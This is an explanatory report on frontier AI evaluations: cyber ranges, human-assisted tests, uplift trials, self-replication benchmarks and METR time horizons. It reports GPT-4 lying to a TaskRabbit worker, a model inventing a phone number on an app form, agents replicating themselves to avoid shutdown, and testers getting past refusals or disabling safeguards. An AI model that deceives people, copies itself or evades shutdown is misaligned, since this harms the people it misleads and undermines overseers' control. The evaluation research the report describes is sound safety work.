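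AISI plans to test the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Comparing the results would separate a model's ability to break in from its ability to move around afterwards. If a model succeeded in 80% of runs from the foothold and 40% from outside, it would probably be getting in about half the time. This assumes that the access it gains is as useful as the access the testers provide, but a model that breaks in through a minor web server might end up further from the research domain than one that starts with a well-placed foothold.

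### Kimi K3.1 Pro and safeguards that anyone can remove

For models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, a test without safeguards needs no special justification. The developer can't monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the model. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

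A week after the Zero Energy results, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed one from Anthropic on three new ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June, while Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that both models had the same scaffold and Kali Linux tools, with no internet access. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi refused nothing.

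One of the ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with real-time antivirus on every machine, signed network traffic and no weaker login methods. Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This difference is too small to put either model ahead. Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

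The ranges differ in difficulty, so the success rates make sense only alongside the defences:

| Range | Defences | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with planted flaws and no defensive software | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Basic security guidance, including antivirus | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 of 10; Mythos 5 2 of 10 |
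| Zero Energy | Expert-reviewed design, separate forests, endpoint protection, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 none |

Kimi's 3 of 10 and Mythos Preview's first 3 of 10 look the same, but Kimi had to deal with antivirus and better-protected logins.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot tried to limit Kimi's hacking ability by removing hacking data before it released the weights. Kimi still matched Mythos 5, though it might have been even stronger without that step. The protection may not last either, since people with the weights can train the model further. In October, AISI found that filtering the training data of open protein models worked as a safeguard but might not survive such retraining. That finding may not apply to hacking skills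 in a language model.

Kimi is also a practical reason to test closed models without their safeguards. In July, AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on hacking, and it says the gap has broadly held. Testing a closed model with its safeguards off therefore gives a rough forecast of what anyone will soon be able to download. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if the gap persists, an open model might match it between March and June 2027. The forecast could be well off, because AISI has warned that past gaps don't predict whether open models will reproduce the largest recent jumps.

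### Conditions that make a test harder

Some test conditions make the task harder for the model. Without internet access, it can't read about a newly published flaw, download a specialised tool or look up how an unfamiliar program works. In Zero Energy, some flaws fixed after the last software updates may have been public by the time of the test. A real attacker could have read about them online, but the model could use only what it had learned in training or could discover itself.

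Evaluators have good reason to cut off the internet, because in 2026 models sometimes obtained solutions or reached systems outside a test, which can invalidate a score.

Zero Energy also lacked many of the ordinary ways into a company. It had no employees whom an attacker could have tricked by email after failing to get past a carefully secured server. It had no cloud services and none of the old machines and forgotten accounts that collect on real networks. A smaller network is easier to search, as Thesis9 points out, but it also offers fewer ways in.

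The goal was unusually strict too. Only the research administrator's hash counted, though an attacker might be satisfied with contracts from the corporate network or one researcher's mailbox. A run that failed to reach the research domain could still have been a serious breach, so Sol's result of zero doesn't mean it could do no damage on such a network.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve them. That is true of what the models can do in Zero Energy, but it doesn't carry over to a monitored company. A security team, which the tests lacked, could lower the success rate there by more than internet access and a larger budget would raise it, and these runs don't show which effect would be larger.

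## People who work with the model during a test

Nobody advised the models while they attacked Zero Energy. In other tests, a person stays involved after the start, sometimes only to press buttons for the model and sometimes to tell it what to try next. An early example is a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4, which became famous because the model lied to someone it had hired.

### Who did what in the TaskRabbit test

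Before GPT-4's release, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. The team was then part of the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit. In one run, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI published a short description, which Vice and other outlets picked up. The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* gives a fuller account and includes a redacted transcript.

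The idea of hiring a person seems to have come from the researchers. The transcript opens with what read as their instructions, which said that GPT-4 couldn't solve CAPTCHAs because it couldn't process images, and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Its task was to hire a human to open an account there. The researchers also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker from the list.

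GPT-4 had no browser because the team hadn't built one yet. It wrote commands, such as to click a particular button, and a researcher carried them out and described the resulting page in text. The researcher was lenient when a command was ambiguous.

The worker soon created the account, but when GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA. It planned to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself, which presumably couldn't have seen it either. The researcher deleted that thought and wrote instead that GPT-4 couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but its worker could. GPT-4 then went back to the chat, asked for help and sent a screenshot.

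The worker's answer led only to another CAPTCHA. When GPT-4 returned to the chat with the new one, the worker had jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was and make up an excuse, so it claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the CAPTCHA and got a five-star review and a 10% tip. But GPT-4 never got into the account, because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it submitted the answer, plausibly because relaying everything through a person was so slow. The researcher decided not to bother the worker again.

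The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised how people told the story of GPT-4 and TaskRabbit. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, cites her point that GPT-4 wasn't fully autonomous, since a person gave it hints several times when it got stuck. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that people who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They compare the episode to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which trainers unknowingly prompted a chimpanzee called Nim to make the right signs.

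Summerfield and colleagues also object that, without a public transcript, nobody can tell whether the researcher encouraged the lie. The redacted transcript contains no hint about lying, which largely resolves this objection. Some doubt remains because the exact wording of the main prompt is still secret, and giving the model a false name may have nudged it towards hiding what it was.

Mitchell was right about autonomy. The transcript shows only one hint in the middle of the run, but it came when GPT-4 had chosen a plan that probably couldn't work. GPT-4 might have thought of the worker again later without the hint, but we can't tell from a single run. Her criticism doesn't apply to the lie, because GPT-4 itself decided to deceive the worker and chose the excuse. However, the worker asked about robots in a conversation that GPT-4 had resumed only because of the hint. The test is therefore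 good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a suspicious person, but poor evidence that it could have got into that situation without help.

In this run, it was fair for people to click buttons for the model, since any competent programmer could have built a browsing tool to do the same. But people shouldn't have replaced the model's plan if the aim was to find out whether GPT-4 could adapt to obstacles by itself. The Alignment Research Center explains that, at the time, it let people help when the model got stuck for reasons that seemed fairly trivial, because it wanted to explore abilities just out of the model's reach. In its next study, people stepped in only to get past refusals.

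### Clearing obstacles from the model's path

A good argument for stepping in is that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, it might find a serious flaw in a program but fail the run because its scaffold crashed. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, mention refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure faults as obstacles of this kind. Nobody can clear them by hand across hundreds of benchmark tasks, so a benchmark may count them as the model's failures, whereas a person overseeing one long test can deal with them as they arise.

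Kapoor and colleagues want to find the most a model can achieve in favourable conditions, because something that works once with help may soon work widely without it. In OpenAI's simulated shop, for example, models succeeded with hints about three months before they succeeded without them.

In their own experiment, published in May 2026, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The model ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and had full control of a Mac. The researchers kept the coding easy because they were more interested in whether the model could handle security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's reviewers. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later.

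People stepped in five times. Four of these were because Apple's rules require a person at certain points or because OpenClaw crashed. The only avoidable one came when the model couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it earlier. It asked for help, then found a stored key that let it carry on.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had reached a decision. The model itself changed its methods to reduce this waste, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers had also spent $50 and about eight hours preparing the computer, the accounts and the logging, more than ten times as long as the model took to build and submit the app. But someone who wanted to publish a hundred apps could reuse most of this preparation.

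Whether this counts as autonomous depends on the concern. If the concern is spam, as it might be for Apple, the interventions hardly matter, because one person could provide them for many apps. If the concern is a model that publishes software nobody asked for, the login step that needs a person is a real barrier, and so is a crash that nobody repairs. Whether help with CAPTCHAs matters also depends on what is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their model that it could freely hand CAPTCHAs to a person, which made sense in a test of app publishing but would not have in the GPT-4 run, where getting past CAPTCHAs was the task.

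An evaluator therefore has to decide which obstacles are incidental, and can get this wrong. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call. They also warn that headline results can overstate a model's autonomy if evaluators don't carefully document their interventions.

Even a careful count of the help a model receives can mislead. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the model made one up instead of asking the researchers. If it had asked, the count would have risen to six, and the model would have looked less autonomous even though it had behaved better. The researchers suspect they may have encouraged the invention by telling the model they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. They found the invented number only by reading the logs. Apple's reviewers missed it, along with a sound switch that did nothing.

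### How OpenAI's experts tested Astra

The person's role matters most when a formal threshold depends on it. The first condition for OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, does not allow human intervention. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached that level. The company's evidence included benchmarks, Irregular's tests and some long attacks that its own experts supervised.

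The most striking benchmark result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model can earn partial credit on each flaw by demonstrating some of 16 abilities, which range from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

Astra can earn a perfect score without succeeding every time, because it gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one that runs arbitrary code for full credit. Suppose a model succeeded in half its attempts on every flaw, and that attempts were independent. It would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of exploiting a given flaw at least once in five attempts, and roughly a 27% chance (0.969^41) of exploiting all 41. With a success rate of 70% per attempt, it would get a perfect score about 90% of the time.

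Astra may also have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, so it recalled a different published flaw and broke in with that. OpenAI therefore added its test on 20 newer V8 flaws, which became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

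OpenAI notes that its published results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue, a programme that loosens the model's restrictions for approved defenders. It reports that with this access, Astra completed 92% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, compared with 2.4% without it.

ExploitBench provides little evidence about the first Critical condition, because people have already found the flaws it uses. The supervised attacks are a much closer test of that condition. OpenAI points out that a security researcher who works with a model normally tells it where to look, shares ideas and helps it out of dead ends. In these tests, OpenAI let its experts watch for safety problems and check the results, but prohibited them from offering knowledge or ideas, or influencing the direction of the research.

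The experts still shaped the test before it began. They set the goal of compromising a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core of the system, and supplied the source code, working copies of the software and ordinary tools for analysing programs. Astra also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents at once in Codex. An attacker with enough money could arrange most of this, but possibly not the source code, which is public for only some browsers and operating systems. OpenAI is withholding the product names while the makers fix the flaws, so it is unclear whether the code used in this test is public.

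Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack escaped the sandbox (the barrier meant to contain malicious pages) and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours.

That request was a mild intervention. The experts told Astra that its work wasn't finished, but not how to finish it. A real attacker would have found that out as soon as the exploit failed on someone's computer. The mistake may also have helped Astra by giving it an easier version of the problem to solve first. Astra succeeded against the official browser after a total of 41 hours, but nobody knows whether it would have succeeded if it had faced the full protections from the start.

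Within 12 hours, Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's announcement describes an attack that combined several flaws, while the system card, published two days later, describes a complete exploit that used one. Either way, the attacker would already need to be running programs on the machine.

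The rules of these tests were much stricter than OpenAI's summary, "without a person guiding each step", so the evidence on autonomy is better than that wording suggests. But OpenAI doesn't say what the "minimal human interaction" after the opening prompt consisted of. It also describes two successes without saying how often Astra fails, and two targets fall short of the "many" systems that the threshold requires.

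### Whether Irregular found the opposite

Irregular tested Astra on far more targets. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server, but it had no success against fully hardened targets.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that Astra broke into a hardened browser. Astra achieved less in Irregular's own browser test. It found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code, but Irregular had turned the sandbox off. Against a normal browser, Astra would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox, and OpenAI says Astra made that escape.

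OpenAI and Irregular tested Astra under different conditions. OpenAI let it use the web and work on one browser for 41 hours, with dozens of subagents available. Irregular kept it off the public internet and gave it 226 challenges, so it may well have had less time for each. As with Zero Energy, the testers may also mean different things by "hardened". Both findings can be true if Astra can break into some well-defended software given enough time but usually doesn't.

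Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, and those predictions were only partly right:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The Elite challenges do seem to be much harder than the rest, but there are only seven. If Astra had a 35% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 5% of the time. Its failure on all seven rules out that it solves such challenges routinely, but not that it could solve one occasionally.

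The disagreement about the Critical threshold is over the word "many". OpenAI's supervised attacks show that Astra can break into at least two hardened products with almost no human involvement. Irregular's results suggest that it would fail against most hardened products. OpenAI's decision was still reasonable in September, given how much damage wrongly clearing the model could do, but the evidence for the first condition was weaker than the announcement implied.

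Neither company reported how Astra performs with a skilled hacker steering it. OpenAI got a cleaner measure of autonomy by forbidding advice, but it also excluded the way OpenAI says most people do this work. An expert who kept Astra out of dead ends might have cut the 29 hours considerably, or broken into a target that Astra couldn't breach alone. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare experts working with Astra, experts working without it and Astra by itself.

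### When the model helps the person

Researchers who study biological risks already make comparisons like this, because their main worry is what a person could do with a model's help. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and its Critical level concerns an expert pursuing a new one. Its Critical level for hacking, by contrast, can require that no human intervenes.

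Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a proper uplift trial needs three conditions. In one, people work without the model but with search engines and other ordinary resources. In another, the model works alone. In the third, people work with the model. If H is the performance of people alone, A that of the model alone and C that of people and model combined, then

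uplift = C / H

and

synergy = C / max(H, A).

An uplift of 2 means that people do twice as well with the model as without it. Synergy above 1 means that a person and the model together do better than either does alone. Testing the model alone (the A condition) shows whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

Consider two invented models tested with the same novices, 10% of whom can complete a task unaided:

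| | Model alone | Novice with model | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 20% | 2 | 0.33 |
| Model 2 | 5% | 30% | 3 | 3 |

Suppose Model 1 is far better at working alone, but Model 2 helps novices more. Perhaps novices misunderstand Model 1 because it writes for specialists, while Model 2 asks what went wrong and explains the next step. A test of autonomy would rank Model 1 as more dangerous, but an uplift trial would rank Model 2 higher, so neither can replace the other.

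Human help can make an even bigger difference to a model's score in a laboratory. A language model without a robot can't grow cells, so it would score zero working alone, however much it knows. The researcher who clicked buttons for GPT-4 did a job that a simple program could have done, but a novice who carries out a model's laboratory instructions needs steady hands and must notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

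This may partly explain why models can do well on written biology tests without helping novices much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

This result is much more reassuring about large effects than about small ones. Suppose half the novices in such a trial have a model, and 5% of those without one finish the tasks. If the model raised that figure to 25%, the trial would detect the difference more than nine times in ten, but if it raised it to 10%, only about one time in five. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be dangerous, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and test whether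 the results rule it out. They suggest a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect.

Uplift expressed as a ratio can mislead when few people succeed. If none of 20 novices completes a task unaided and one of 20 does so with a model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model may have made a harmful task possible for people who couldn't do it before. That is a sensible reason to investigate, but a single novice succeeding by luck can trigger the warning.

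The trial's models are also more than a year old, and newer ones know more. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra got 57.8% on VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge, the highest score SecureBio had seen. When a helpful-only version reproduced AI models for biology from published papers, it reached 83% of the original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results measure what Astra knows about virology and what it can do on a computer by itself, but not how much further a novice would get with it.

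Experts served as judges in SecureBio's work. In a test of evading safety screening, one of Astra's answers was the first that SecureBio had seen earn full marks, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the approach would be efficient or reliable and left open whether it would work in practice. Expert reviewers can spot a plan that is worse than it looks, but their review can't show whether a person could carry it out or whether the model could help that person fix it after the first failure. OpenAI expects that someone making a known pathogen would need this kind of repeated troubleshooting.

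Trials with people take months, while developers release new models every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. New trials would serve only as spot checks or as follow-ups to alarming estimates. This would save a lot of time, but the estimates are reliable only if the relationship stays the same from one model to the next. A model that could watch a novice through a camera and point out mistakes might give far more uplift than its predecessor, even if both got the same score on a written test.

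## Tests of self-replication and of AI research

In biology, evaluators mostly worry about what a person could do with a model's help. With self-replication, they mostly worry about a model acting without anyone's help, because copies running outside the developer's control would be hard to find and switch off. Automated AI research raises both worries, since a model could speed up a company's researchers or eventually replace them. Evaluators still give the models a lot of help when testing either ability.

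### Replication in four parts

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment and colleagues, 2023) describes METR's first set of agent tasks. The researchers built four simple agents out of language models and tools, and gave them 12 tasks related to gathering resources, making copies of themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones. Because the tasks were easier than real replication, these failures were good evidence that the agents couldn't replicate. The researchers warned that the results were weak evidence of what the next generation of models could do.

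AISI's *RepliBench*, a benchmark from 2025, is about autonomous replication, which AISI defines as an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet. It splits this ability into four parts. A test of any one part has to supply what the model would otherwise have got from the others:

| Part | What the model must do | What a separate test supplies |
|---|---|---|
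| Obtaining resources | Get money and computers | A particular service or target to try |
| Copying the weights | Get the weights out of wherever they are stored | A way into the system that holds them |
| Setting up the copy | Install the weights and scaffold and start them | The weights and a suitable machine |
| Persisting | Keep the copy running for a long time | A machine on which it can run |

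*RepliBench* tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and steal model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies require, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when given the hardest version of each family's tasks. The researchers concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the steps involved and were improving quickly.

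Even a model that passed all four parts separately might not be able to replicate. In a test of the third part, the testers give the model the weights and a working machine. A model acting alone would have to use whatever it had obtained earlier, perhaps a machine with too little memory or an account that the provider was about to close. It would also have to decide what to do next, which the testers specify when they test each part separately. As with the invented four-step attack described earlier, a model can have a good average score on the parts and still have only a tiny chance of completing the whole.

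The scores also count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in 6.7% of independent runs scores 50%. Ten attempts are realistic for installing software on a rented machine but less so for passing an identity check, because a company that spots a forged passport may block the customer and examine the next application more carefully.

These models were weakest at passing identity checks, which is also where a human accomplice could help most. Someone who wanted to release a self-replicating agent could open the accounts with their own identity documents. The models' trouble with these checks was therefore less reassuring about misuse than about a model acting alone.

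### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported much more alarming results. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested agents based on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The agents created live, separate copies of themselves in 50% of trials with Llama and 90% with Qwen. The team's second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including some using models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

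"No human intervention" is accurate in the sense that nobody stepped in during the runs, but the researchers had done a good deal beforehand. They had prompted the agent to replicate itself and given it a scaffold that let it plan, run commands and read the results. The machine already held the agent's weights and code, and it was powerful enough to run the model. The agent had to find the right files, copy them, start the copy and deal with any errors. In the basic experiment, the copy ran on the same machine as the original, so unplugging that machine would have stopped both.

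The experiments by Pan and colleagues mostly test the third of RepliBench's four parts, which is replicating onto a computer. The agent didn't have to pay for the computer, pass an identity check or get its weights past any security. The experiments also touched on persistence. Pan and colleagues report that the agents could use replication to avoid being shut down and could create chains of copies, though this is less demanding than keeping a copy running for months while people look for it.

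In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the Fudan team describes earlier evaluations as tests of subtasks and its own as the first end-to-end test of replication. Earlier evaluators had said that models lacked the creativity, planning, problem-solving and persistence to complete some of those subtasks. The team argues that its task draws on the same abilities, so it takes its successes as evidence that models have them. It also reports that some systems adapted when a machine lacked software or hardware they needed.

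Leaving weight theft out of a self-replication test is realistic for open models such as Llama and Qwen, because anyone can download their weights. For a closed model, the omission removes what may be the hardest part of self-replication.

Supplying the machine is harder to justify. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card can hold. An agent of that size would need to rent or break into expensive hardware. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes, or less if compressed, so it could run on many more machines, but it is likely to be worse at breaking into them.

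The Fudan and RepliBench results are compatible, though the Fudan team announced that models had crossed a red line and AISI saw no credible threat. The Fudan team counted a running copy as replication, while AISI was concerned with copies that can spread across the internet. I find the Fudan experiments convincing evidence that fairly weak models could install themselves on a prepared machine, but weak evidence that those models could have obtained the machine.

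### Newer replication tests

Later tests were designed to close some of these gaps. *SOCK* (White and Alhetairshi, 2025) requires a copy to run, persist and work in different computing environments. It has five tasks and grades replication and persistence on separate scales. A model that can start a copy but not keep it running would therefore get a high grade for replication and a low one for persistence, which is more informative than a single yes or no.

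The website Live in the Future discusses a more recent experiment in which models also had to hack into other machines, with success rates from 6% to 81%. The models therefore had to obtain their own computers, one of the steps that the basic Fudan experiment left out.

Critics object that the targets were weak. Real companies separate their networks, install security patches automatically and require cryptographic keys for logging in. They also tend to guard machines with expensive graphics chips most closely, and a large model needs those machines. Live in the Future quotes a comparison to setting off a fire alarm "in a building made of stone".

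The objection is a good argument against the claim that a model could now spread anywhere, but a less persuasive reason to ignore the result. A replicating model could choose its targets, as the ransomware gangs described earlier do, and would need only a few badly protected machines powerful enough to run it. The number of such machines matters as much as the model's hacking ability, and an experiment with planted weaknesses can't measure that number.

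Published scores on the older benchmark, *RepliBench*, are badly out of date. TakeoverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists a top score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and marks the entry as 13 months without an update. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably take over part of AISI's hardened network. The newest models are very likely better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at stealing weights or hijacking computers, so the old scores offer little reassurance about them.

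### How METR measures a time horizon

Tests of AI research ability have kept up with new models somewhat better. METR introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the results are combined into a single number.

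METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. A curve of this type can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

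where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

A model with a 16-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of tasks that take people 16 hours, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

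### The help inside the tasks

METR gives models help that is easy to overlook because every model gets it. The task instructions are precise and contain everything needed to understand the goal. A program must be able to check whether the goal has been met. METR also prepares the computing environment and fixes it when it breaks. Before the main test, it uses a separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures.

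Much of this help is sensible, because a vague task would be unfair to both people and models, and a test on a broken computer wouldn't measure the ability of either. The human professionals generally get the same instructions and tools, so the help doesn't bias the comparison in any obvious way. But the comparison leaves out deciding which problem is worth solving and what a solution looks like, which can be the hardest part of research, because someone has already done it.

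A researcher might instead be told only that a new training method is disappointing. They would have to decide whether to fix it or drop it, find out what colleagues had already tried, and choose an experiment that would settle the matter. They would have no automated check to show whether they had chosen badly.

METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. METR likens the times it reports for people to complete tasks to those of a new employee or freelancer, who lacks an experienced colleague's background. A task listed at eight hours may therefore take a regular member of the team much less time.

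### Why long horizons are hard to measure

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range. The Decoder quotes METR as saying that its tasks could still distinguish a "much more capable model" from the best models then known, but they could no longer give precise comparisons.

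A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and testers need many tasks that the model fails to find it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. If a model solves nearly all of the long tasks, its horizon depends on a few failures and on estimates of how long those tasks would take a person.

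The uncertainty was already large for the previous generation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is about the same as METR's best estimate for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR expanded its task set and changed the software that runs the tests, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new figures mostly stayed within the old margins of error, but the trend looked steeper, with the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131.

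*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. It allows for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen horizons by 28–47%, because people who gave up would presumably have needed more time than those who finished. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

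These errors may partly offset each other. Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, while using people who don't know the project makes them look longer than they would be for an experienced colleague. Nobody knows the net effect, so a policy that depended on whether a model had reached exactly 16 hours would be unreliable, even if the general trend were sound.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' abilities in AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR revised its approach in November 2026. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in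 MIT Technology Review.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. If METR wanted three successful human attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, it would need 3,600 hours of skilled work, or nearly two years for one full-time professional, and any failed attempts would add to that. By the time the results were ready, a new model might have solved most of the tasks.

Open-ended tasks are also difficult because people have to judge the answers. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, whose app experiment appears earlier in this report, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

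The weakness on these tasks probably stems in part from how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the successful ones. This works best when a program can check success, as it can in coding and mathematics. A program can also check success on METR's older tasks, so they test the kind of work that training improves most. A time horizon measured on them may be a poor guide to how well a model chooses a research direction.

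### Evidence from real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the work that models do inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

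Part of that gap comes from extrapolation, because the METR figures in this comparison are estimates that other people derived from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, not measurements of the same models on METR's tasks. The companies' tasks and scoring also differ from METR's, so messy work alone can't explain the ratio of 33. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own finding that models do worse when tasks are messy and people judge the whole result.

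Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave models some of its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI mostly does research, so these tasks are probably closer than a coding benchmark to the parts of AI research that depend on judgement.

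A model can still save a researcher days of programming, even if the researcher has to rewrite the report it produces. The researcher supplies the judgement that the model lacks, much as the expert who picks the fourth flaw does in a hacking test.

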